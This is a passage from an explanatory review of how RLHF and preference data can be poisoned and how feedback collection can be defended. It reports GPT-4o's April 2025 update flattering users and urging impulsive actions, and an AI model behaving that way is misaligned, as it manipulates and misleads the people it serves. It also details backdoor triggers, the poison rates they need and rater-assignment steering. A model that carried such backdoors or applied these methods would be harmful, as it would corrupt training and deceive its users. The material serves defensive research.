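A higher poison rate helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements and by putting more triggered prompts into the reinforcement-learning stage, which reused the reward model's training prompts. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists false votes partly because it already has to handle honest disagreement.

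The 5 per cent threshold depended on the setup. With 3 per cent poison, the attack worked if the developer ran the reinforcement-learning stage twice, though less strongly than at 5 per cent. It also worked at 3 per cent if the attacker targeted only one harmful subject, but that backdoor had a limited effect on other subjects. When the general attack succeeded, it worked even on subjects that the poisoned data had not covered. This did not happen in models that had only been fine-tuned on the same data, so reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but also made it generalise more widely.

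Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the votes. But they had to use answers that other models had written for an existing dataset, while a real rater could adapt to the answers of the model under attack.

A newer test suggests that the second stage may be even harder to poison than Rando and Tramèr found. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on clean data, then poisoned 5 per cent of its preference data. The finished chatbot showed no meaningful backdoor. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned examples in fine-tuning as well, which could explain the difference, although they report that their attack also works after clean fine-tuning.

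Sanderson and colleagues also found that the stages interact. Clean preference training reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted in fine-tuning to nearly zero, but the backdoor returned if the preference data was also poisoned. With PPO, poisoning both stages was effective even though poisoning either one alone had little effect on the finished model. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore underestimate the risk.

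### Training directly on preferences

With DPO, the chatbot does not have to write a harmful answer before training can reinforce it. DPO uses the same logistic formula, but the score of an answer $y$ comes from the chatbot itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. At the start every score is zero, so the formula gives each recorded preference a probability of 0.5, even when the preferred answer is one the chatbot would almost never write. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. One might expect this to make DPO easier to poison than PPO.

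The evidence is mixed on how much DPO and PPO differ in their vulnerability to poisoning. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) repeated the trigger attack with DPO on three models of about 7 billion parameters, using the same Anthropic data. When they chose the poisoned comparisons at random, the attack needed 4 to 5 per cent of the data, about the same as with PPO. Sanderson and colleagues found a larger difference between the two methods. In their 1.7-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time when they poisoned 2 per cent of the DPO data and none of the fine-tuning data.

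Pathmanathan and colleagues reached a lower figure of 0.5 per cent by choosing the most influential comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average rating was 3.42 with about 210 selected comparisons, 3.43 with about 1,700 random ones and 2.26 with about 210 random ones. When a clean reward model scored harm instead, the 210 selected comparisons produced a lower score than the 1,700 random ones, at 2.46 against 3.02.

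To select the comparisons, an attacker needed the clean dataset and the means to train a copy of the victim's model on it, which few raters would have. A different model would be an unreliable substitute, because the most influential comparisons varied between models. The top 0.5 per cent for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22 per cent, but those for Llama 2 had almost nothing in common with either.

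Attacks without a trigger were far harder. To make a model more harmful in general, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25 per cent of the data even when they selected which comparisons to poison, and about 50 per cent when they chose them at random. In these attacks, honest votes on similar prompts contradict the false ones.

Theoretical work also supports this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analysed a simplified form of DPO in which an attacker reverses existing votes to steer the whole model towards a chosen behaviour. It proved that the minimum number of reversed votes grows with how strongly the clean data pulls the model away from that behaviour. It also cites an earlier result that an attacker who adds new comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. By contrast, a near-constant number of poisoned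 examples was enough to plant simple backdoors in pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Large differences between models

Fu and colleagues compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In one attack, the poisoned comparisons taught the models to mention a particular company, politician or political topic when a trigger was present. The researchers used another model to insert the name into answers that raters had already preferred. Many of these examples could pass as clean-label poisoning, since a good answer is still good if it mentions a company in passing. But this attack requires editing answers, which an ordinary rater cannot do.

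The poison rate was 3 per cent. Fu and colleagues measured success by how much more often the model mentioned the name than a model trained on clean data did. The table gives results for three model series, in percentage points.

| Model | Average over four names | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 8.0 | 2.5–17.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 29.2 | 6.4–56.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 15.7 | 1.7–32.6 |
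| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.0 | 1.7–77.7 |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 78.3 | 72.1–83.7 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 54.0 | 18.5–76.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 66.9 | 4.3–95.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 12.0 | 2.1–25.2 |
| Yi-1.5, 6 billion | 2.3 | 1.7–2.9 |
| Yi-1.5, 9 billion | 0.7 | 0.1–1.8 |

Across all 22 models, the average ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 points. Larger models were more vulnerable in some series and less vulnerable in others, so size does not reliably protect a model. Results varied so much between names within a single model that testing one name would be a poor way to predict the result for another. When the trigger was absent, most poisoned models mentioned the names about as often as clean models did. The main exception was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with an average change of 7 points.

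With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the second attack made answers worse in one respect when the trigger was present. Helpfulness scores from a separate reward model fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model attacked, but honesty scores fell by at most 12. In a test on one model, four alternatives to DPO reduced the average damage only slightly, from 30.0 points to between 22.7 and 28.6.

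Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01 to 5 per cent. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the name of a car company, they found

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is how often the model mentioned the company and $r$ is the poison rate. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their own equation suggests otherwise for low rates. It predicts that the company would appear in about 0.07 per cent of answers at a rate of 0.1 per cent, 4.5 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent, and 79 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. The effect grows quickly near the top of this range, but below 1 per cent it would be hard to notice. The equation also can't hold much beyond the tested range, because it reaches 100 per cent at a rate of 5.2 per cent.

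Some backdoors responded to triggers that were not in the training data. In one experiment, the poisoned comparisons mentioned one of two years, and the clean ones mentioned earlier years. A Llama 3 model trained on them scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt mentioned an earlier year and about 27 when it mentioned a poisoned year. It scored 28 and 32 for the next two years, which had not appeared in training. Searching the training data for the exact text that activates such a backdoor could therefore find nothing. But a backdoor that responds to more inputs is also more likely to be discovered by accident.

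### Votes from ordinary users

In all these experiments, the attacker could edit the training records or at least write the prompts for paid work. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what an ordinary chatbot user could do. Their attacker could choose prompts and vote answers up or down, but only the model could write the answers.

Such a user can only reinforce something the model has already written, so they must first get it to write the unwanted answer some of the time. When the researchers tested whether this was possible, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43 per cent of attempts, and two open models with 7 billion parameters did so in 47 and 68 per cent. The researchers then created records imitating such a user's votes, rather than voting in a real product, and mixed them with ordinary preference data.

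In their main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr, one of the open models, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single answers marked good or bad. They then tested the model with ordinary questions, both as a choice between two answers and in open-ended form.

| Planted behaviour | False or insecure option chosen | Open-ended answers |
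|---|---|---|
| False facts about an invented animal | 5% before, 51–65% after | Rare |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Rare |
| Computer code with a security flaw | 53% after | 60% after |

The two figures for the invented animal come from different kinds of prompt. With only two options, a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time, so 51 per cent shows that the model had stopped favouring the truth, but not that it had learned the false claim. The 65 per cent figure and the financial news results are stronger evidence that the votes changed what the model treated as true. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

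False facts seldom carried over to open-ended answers. Even when the researchers poisoned half of 10,000 examples, the false statements appeared in only 16 per cent of answers. Preference training can teach such facts more thoroughly. When the researchers put the statements directly in the training data as answers to the ordinary questions, the model gave them in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. But a user's votes apply to answers the model gave to contrived prompts, so the model may learn to repeat those answers only after similar prompts.

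Insecure code was easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. A programming assistant has been trained on plenty of careless code, so votes only have to make it write such code more often. This makes the result for code more worrying than the one for invented animals, especially since the insecure code still performs the requested task, so a user may not notice the flaw.

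The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, as in the pretraining experiments. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Changing a commercial chatbot could take far more than 100 votes. If a company trained on one in every 1,000 votes it received, a user would have to cast about 100,000 to get 100 into the data. Companies may also have safeguards that the experiment did not include, as the researchers acknowledge.

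The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, the paper reports a rate of 11 per cent in the two-option test and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. The 11 per cent is far below the 51 to 65 per cent that KTO gave for the same invented facts, although the paper describes the effects of the two methods as comparable. DPO is therefore not immune, but the experiment doesn't show that it is as vulnerable as KTO.

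### Honest raters with chosen tasks

Someone who organises feedback collection could influence a model without any false votes. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who decides which people judge which items. The name refers to electoral gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw districts to change the result without changing anyone's vote.

Suppose Alice would flag a health answer as unsafe with probability 0.8 and a political answer with probability 0.3, while Bob would flag the health answer with probability 0.3 and the political one with probability 0.8. If Alice judges the political answer and Bob the health answer, the expected number of unsafe flags is 0.6. If they swap, it is 1.6, even though each person still judges one answer honestly and each answer still gets one judgement.

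Liu and colleagues tested this on DICES, a dataset in which a large group of people had judged the safety of the same conversations with AI systems. To imitate raters with limited time, they used only a few of each person's judgements. A simulated organiser studied each person's past judgements on 100 conversations, then assigned people to new ones to get as many "unsafe" judgements as possible. The organiser could not see the new judgements in advance or change anyone's workload, the number of judgements per conversation, or the required mix of demographic groups.

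The researchers trained a small language model to predict the judgements and used it to flag unsafe answers in conversations outside its training data. They compared the results with the average for six random assignments made under the same rules. The first two designs are different splits of the same 350 conversations.

| Design | Raters | Training conversations | Change in share flagged unsafe, in percentage points (95% interval) |
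|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 104 | 104 | +63.1 (48.5 to 76.7) |
| Second split | 104 | 104 | +5.0 (0.1 to 12.7) |
| Base design | 144 | 144 | +8.9 (5.0 to 13.1) |
| Larger design | 144 | 432 | +6.1 (−2.6 to 14.1) |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much the effect depends on the details. This is partly because the model flags an answer only if its score passes a fixed threshold, so a change in scores can affect many decisions or hardly any. In an earlier comparison with two random assignments, the share of flagged answers rose from 16 to 72 per cent in the first and from zero to 5 per cent in the second. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in place of the small one, the increases were 37 and 2 points. The 63-point figure therefore shows how large the effect can be, but it does not estimate the typical effect.

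The larger design was inconclusive. Its interval includes zero, and the organiser's choices lowered the share of flagged answers by 5.5 points compared with the first two random assignments. Models trained on different random assignments differed on 13 per cent of decisions, which is more than the effect being measured.

A second dataset, where 48 people had rated how hazardous road scenes looked in short videos, gave more consistent results. By choosing which people rated which videos, the organiser raised a model's average hazard rating by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, or lowered it by 3.5. The intervals for both changes excluded zero.

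The organiser doesn't gain anything by knowing that some people are stricter than others in general. Let $m_{ip}$ be 1 if person $i$ judges item $p$ and 0 otherwise, and divide each predicted judgement into the person's general strictness $a_i$, the item's general riskiness $b_p$, and a part $c_{ip}$ that is particular to that person and item. The total that the organiser tries to raise is

$$\sum_{i,p} m_{ip}(a_i + b_p + c_{ip}) = \sum_i w_i a_i + \sum_p k_p b_p + \sum_{i,p} m_{ip} c_{ip}$$

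where $w_i$ is the person's workload and $k_p$ is the number of judgements the item receives. The rules fix both numbers, so the first two sums are the same for every assignment. The organiser can change only the last sum, which depends on who reacts strongly to what.

An experiment with the videos supports this. With accurate records of past ratings, models steered upwards and downwards differed by an average of 7.0 points. The difference disappeared (−0.2 points) when the researchers took the gaps between each person's past ratings and the predicted ones and shuffled them among the videos that person had rated. Detailed records also mattered for DICES, where linking 100 past judgements to each person instead of 10 raised the share of flagged answers by 49 points in the first split.

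This attack requires much more access than casting false votes. The organiser needs each rater's history and control over the schedule, so the most likely culprit would be a contractor or someone inside the company. But every label is genuine, so checking whether each rater is honest would find nothing wrong.

### User approval without an attacker

In April 2025, users' votes helped to make ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, which its developer, OpenAI, had not intended. The change came in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

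The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI trains its models on several such signals and gives each a weight. It believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 30 per cent, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. At 40 per cent, the frank answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66. A modest change in the weights can therefore change which answer training favours, even if every vote stays the same.

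Reinforcement learning can then turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. The chatbot that best satisfies the PPO objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. The flattering answer then scores higher by $\log(55/45)$, or 0.2, under the reward model's formula. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first and $\beta$ is 0.1, training would multiply the odds of flattery by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The chatbot would then flatter people 88 per cent of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a chatbot can end up much more sycophantic than its raters wanted.

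OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent it. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same votes that had helped to train the model. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it.

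OpenAI's account is good evidence that users' votes can influence a deployed model, which the simulated votes in *LLM Hypnosis* could not show. It does not establish how much of the change the votes caused, because the update also included changes to memory and newer training data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the wider evidence on this question as mostly observational, and says it often leaves unclear whether the reward signal, the training algorithm or both are responsible. The incident also involved a bias shared by a great many users, so it provides little evidence about whether a small group could push a model towards something other users don't want.

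Besides flattery, users may reward other behaviour that goes against their own interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined votes on conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users tended to favour conversations that might weaken their control over their own beliefs or actions. Training a model on these votes could reinforce that behaviour. But each vote applied to a whole conversation, and the researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a different answer.

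## How can the collection of human feedback be protected?

Developers collect human feedback mainly from contractors, crowd-work platforms and the approval buttons in their own products. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the answers, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

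### Carelessness, fraud and sabotage

The best-documented failures involve people who wanted to be paid for little work. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale ran a programme in which experts were supposed to train Google's AI. According to internal documents, contributors filled it with gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. A former manager on one of Scale's crowd platforms said that nobody checked workers' backgrounds or degrees. Some workers whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN to hide where they were connecting from. Scale disputed the report and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* adds that well-qualified AI tutors went months without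 work while others did it for minimal pay.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says it removes anyone it confirms has done this. Reviewers look for repetitive wording and unusually fast work. They must judge the overall pattern and may not use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems of US data workers, and any of these could lead an honest person to take shortcuts.

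Only one person in these reports described sabotage. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to damage the training, and sometimes chose at random. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Choosing the worst answer was a deliberate attempt at data poisoning, but the evidence is one anonymous interview, and nothing shows that it changed a model.

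False votes distort a reward model more than the same number of careless ones. If 80 of 100 honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, adding 30 false votes for B would cut A's lead in the reward model's scores from 1.39 to 0.47. Thirty random votes would add about 15 to each side and cut the lead only to $\log(95/35)$, or 1.00. Enough false votes would put B ahead, while more random votes would be expected only to bring A's lead closer to zero. Ratings that a contractor has copied from a chatbot may be worse than random ones, because the chatbot can repeat the same bias across thousands of items.

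### Several raters for each item

A developer can ask several people to judge each item and use the majority's answer. Suppose 5 per cent of raters are malicious, honest raters always agree, and the developer assigns three raters to each item at random. Malicious raters control the result only if at least two of the three are malicious, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007$$

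or about 0.7 per cent. With one rater per item they would control 5 per cent, so the developer gets a sevenfold reduction for three times the work.

The table assumes 1,000 raters with equal workloads, 50 of whom are malicious. The calculation fails if malicious raters can end up on the same items more often than by chance.

| How raters get their items | Share of results that malicious raters control |
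|---|---|
| One random rater per item | 5% |
| Three random raters per item | 0.7% |
| Five random raters per item | 0.1% |
| Three per item, with all 50 malicious raters in one team of 100 | 5% |
| Three per item, with malicious raters choosing their items in pairs | 7.5% |

In the last row, the group's 50 members form 25 pairs, and each pair outvotes the honest third rater on every item it judges. Letting raters choose their own tasks can therefore make three raters per item less safe than one. The second-to-last row resembles what may have happened at Scale, where the former manager said another department had "dumped 800 spammers" into one team.

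Disagreement among honest raters also weakens the protection. Suppose each honest rater picks the better answer only 75 per cent of the time. With three random raters per item, the majority is wrong on 15.6 per cent of items if everyone is honest, and on 20.0 per cent if 5 per cent of raters always pick the worse answer. The malicious raters add 4.4 percentage points of error, compared with 0.7 if honest raters were always right, because one malicious vote decides any item on which two honest raters split. With a single rater per item, they would add 3.75 points. Using three raters still makes the results more accurate overall, but it does not reduce the attackers' influence on contested items.

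### Limiting what one contributor can do

A rater who also writes the prompts, as in the dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, can both add a trigger and cast a false vote. To prevent one person from doing both, a developer can send each prompt to a second person, chosen at random, for rating. If 5 per cent of people are malicious, both the writer and the rater will be malicious in only $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25 per cent, of cases. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a poison rate of 0.5 per cent made the reward models favour harmful answers, and poisoning the chatbot took 5 per cent. The malicious writers' other prompts would go to honest raters, whose votes would teach the reward model to ignore the trigger. Splitting the roles helps less if the trigger is a common name or topic, because malicious raters can then cast false votes on honest people's prompts that contain it.

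Developers can catch careless raters by including test items whose right answers they already know. Suppose a rater must get at least 16 of 20 right. Someone who guesses between two answers has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing, while someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance. Among 10,000 honest raters with 90 per cent accuracy, however, the test would reject about 430. It would catch a saboteur who always chose the worst answer, but not one who voted falsely only when a trigger appeared, because the developer does not know which trigger to put in the test.

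A cap on votes per account limits the influence of people who pass the test. In *LLM Hypnosis*, 100 simulated votes among 10,000 ordinary examples had a clear effect. If the developer used at most five votes per account, an attacker would need at least 20 accounts to supply that many. Since the number of false votes matters more than their share, the cap should not grow with the dataset. For paid work, a low cap means recruiting and training more people.

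Caps do little to stop someone who can open new accounts, as the returning workers at Scale apparently did. A developer can look for accounts that share payment details or devices, or that vote alike. Two honest raters who each pick the better answer 75 per cent of the time will agree on 62.5 per cent of items, and have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. But 1,000 raters form almost 500,000 pairs, so if they all judged the same 20 items, about 40 honest pairs would match perfectly by chance. A match therefore justifies investigating an account, but not banning it immediately.

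TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible documents in which Scale labelled some workers as "cheating" and named others it had "mistakenly banned". Contractors said anyone with the link could edit some of the documents, so an outsider might have been able to change Scale's records of which workers it trusted. Scale has since stopped its users from sharing such documents publicly.

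### Fixing some assignments in advance

These controls are meant to detect dishonest people, but an organiser can also steer a model by choosing which honest raters judge which items. To limit this, Liu and colleagues tested a rule called public reservation. A public procedure first makes half of the assignments without using anyone's past judgements. The organiser then makes the rest without changing anyone's workload or the number of raters per item.

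They tested the rule on hazard ratings of road videos and measured the gap between a model steered upwards and one steered downwards, on a 100-point scale. The gap fell by about 61 per cent with both types of image model tested, from 7.04 to 2.76 points with one and from 9.00 to 3.47 with the other. All 864 ratings remained in use. The rule fixed only half of the assignments, but the gap may have fallen by more than half because the fixed assignments also limit how the organiser can arrange the rest. Some steering was still possible, and the rule would offer less protection if the organiser could rerun the public procedure until it gave a convenient result.

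Restricting the organiser's information also helped. The gap was 2.31 points when the organiser could link only 16 past ratings to each person, compared with 7.04 points when the organiser could link 288. A rule that fixed how many videos of each kind a person judged had a smaller effect. The gap was 4.99 points under that rule, compared with 6.54 under a control rule that grouped the videos differently. The same kind of rule did not clearly help with judgements of chatbot safety. In one split of that data, the gap in the share of answers flagged as unsafe was 24 points wider under the rule than under the controls.

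Liu and colleagues also corrected the video models after training, with 576 ratings that were not used to train them. Before the correction, steering had raised the share of videos flagged as highly hazardous by 12.5 points or lowered it by 9.5. After they shifted and rescaled the scores to fit these ratings, neither change was distinguishable from zero. If the organiser controls this second set of ratings, the correction could reintroduce the same bias.

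### Training that tolerates false votes

Some false votes will get past any collection system, so researchers have also tried to make the training less sensitive to them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a form of DPO that limits the effect of swapped votes without trying to identify them.

Their theory covers a simple model that scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features. For comparison $i$, let $v_i$ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let $z_i$ measure how strongly the model currently favours the preferred answer. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is the usual DPO constant, the comparison contributes $\beta(\sigma(z_i)-1)v_i$ to the gradient. Swapping the vote reverses the signs of $v_i$ and $z_i$ and changes the contribution to $\beta\sigma(z_i)v_i$.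 The difference between the two is

$$\beta\sigma(z_i)v_i - \beta(\sigma(z_i)-1)v_i = \beta v_i$$

This does not depend on how far training has progressed. Its size, $s_i = \beta\|v_i\|$, is also the same whichever answer the recorded vote favours, so a developer can calculate it from data that may contain false votes. One version of the method removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s_i$, where $K$ is the largest number of false votes the developer expects. Another version keeps them but gives them less weight.

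The guarantee requires that the attacker has swapped at most $K$ of the $N$ votes, and that training stays within a limited distance of its starting point. The gradient then differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + S_K}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $S_K$ is the sum of the $K$ largest values of $s_i$ and $\delta$ is the next largest. The first part allows for the loss of good data, and the second for false votes among the comparisons that remain. Yang and colleagues prove that a limit on the gradient also limits how far the finished model can be from one trained on clean data.

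Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and $K$ is 50. Fifty comparisons have an $s_i$ of 1.5, and the rest have 0.2. The first part of the limit is then 0.085, and the second is 0.011. With no defence, 50 swapped votes could change the gradient by at most $50 \times 1.5/1000$, or 0.075, so the formula does not prove that removing comparisons is better than doing nothing. But the first part is a worst case. If the removed comparisons would have moved the model in the same average direction as the others, the first part falls to zero and only the 0.011 remains.

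In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues swapped 30 per cent of 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset. They describe this as a severe stress test. The table shows how far each model's preferences diverged from those of a model trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference.

| Votes that the attacker swapped | No removal | Comparisons removed | Comparisons given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
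| Those with the largest $s_i$ | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Those chosen to steer the model towards a target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

All the models in the second row were also penalised for moving far from their starting point. The first row is an ideal case for the defence, because the attacker swapped exactly the votes that the defence removes. Against the targeted attack, removal reduced the divergence by only 9 per cent, although it discarded 48,000 comparisons. When there were fewer false votes, the defences could do more harm than the attack. The developer also has to estimate $K$. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards good data unnecessarily.

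These experiments used small models with 384 fixed text features, so they are weak evidence about chatbots. The guarantee covers only swapped votes, so it does not apply to a contributor who also adds a trigger to the prompts.

### Looking inside the reward model

A developer can inspect a reward model before using it to train a chatbot. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder to separate a reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features. For each feature they calculated

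$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are its total activity on preferred and rejected answers, and $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. A feature with a total of 100 on preferred answers and 300 on rejected ones would score −0.4 if $C$ were 100, which suggests that it represents something raters dislike. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether the highest-ranked features concerned safety. In a check on 500 features, its ratings exactly matched people's for over 80 per cent.

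Shi and colleagues kept 32 safety features and used them to score about 102,000 preference pairs. They removed a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer looked least safe compared with the rejected one, and report that new reward models did better on safety tests. They were removing ordinary doubtful votes from public datasets, so their result does not show that the method would find planted ones. The method could also remove votes from people who had good reason to prefer a less cautious answer.

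*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined a reward model with a known backdoor, 10 per cent of whose training data had been poisoned. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, a detector that used sparse features classified 93 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with 54 per cent for one that used the model's raw activity. Suppressing the features that the trigger activated restored the right preference in 95 per cent of the comparisons that the trigger had reversed, and preserved 96 per cent of the model's correct judgements on ordinary comparisons. But the researchers used examples containing the trigger to choose which features to suppress, so the method is better suited to repairing a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one. Repairing the reward model also does not fix a chatbot already trained on its scores.

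### When disagreement is real

Many of these controls treat unusual votes as suspicious, but people can honestly disagree. DICES, the chatbot-safety dataset that Liu and colleagues used, exists to record such disagreement. Suppose 10 per cent of raters find a certain kind of joke degrading and everyone else finds it harmless. With three random raters and a majority vote, the smaller group's view would prevail on only 2.8 per cent of these items. Majority voting would limit this group's influence as much as it would limit that of an equal number of malicious raters.

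A developer can train on the share of raters who object rather than on the majority's answer, as Liu and colleagues did. This preserves the objections of the 10 per cent, but also the votes of malicious raters. If the two groups vote the same way, no rule based only on votes can keep one and remove the other. Test items don't solve this either, because a contested question has no agreed answer, and choosing one would impose the developer's view. Comparing raters with others from a similar background would be fairer, although an attacker could lie about their background.

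Removing minority votes can change which answer wins. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) explain that preference training acts as a hidden voting rule, often the Borda count. When raters compare every pair of answers equally often, this rule ranks answers by their total votes across all pairs. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. B gets 40 votes against A and 100 against C, for a total of 140, while A gets 60 against each of the others, for a total of 120. B wins, and nobody ranks it last. If the developer first deletes the minority's votes in each comparison as errors, A still has 120 votes but B has only 100, so training would favour A, which 40 per cent of people rank last.

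### Replacing the raters

An AI judge could replace human raters. This would avoid bored raters and raters with extra accounts, but the developer would have to trust the judge's training data. Several copies of one judge will tend to make the same mistakes, which several people may not. If the judge has a backdoor, asking it several times gives no protection. Even judges that nobody has poisoned can be inconsistent. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* searched for paraphrases that would make reward models reverse some correct preferences, and found them for each of the four models it tested.

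For mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer and set the reward without any votes. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that data poisoning is still possible with such rewards. These checks also cannot establish whether a reply is, for example, tactful or too flattering. For such qualities, developers still need human judgement or an AI judge that has learned from it.
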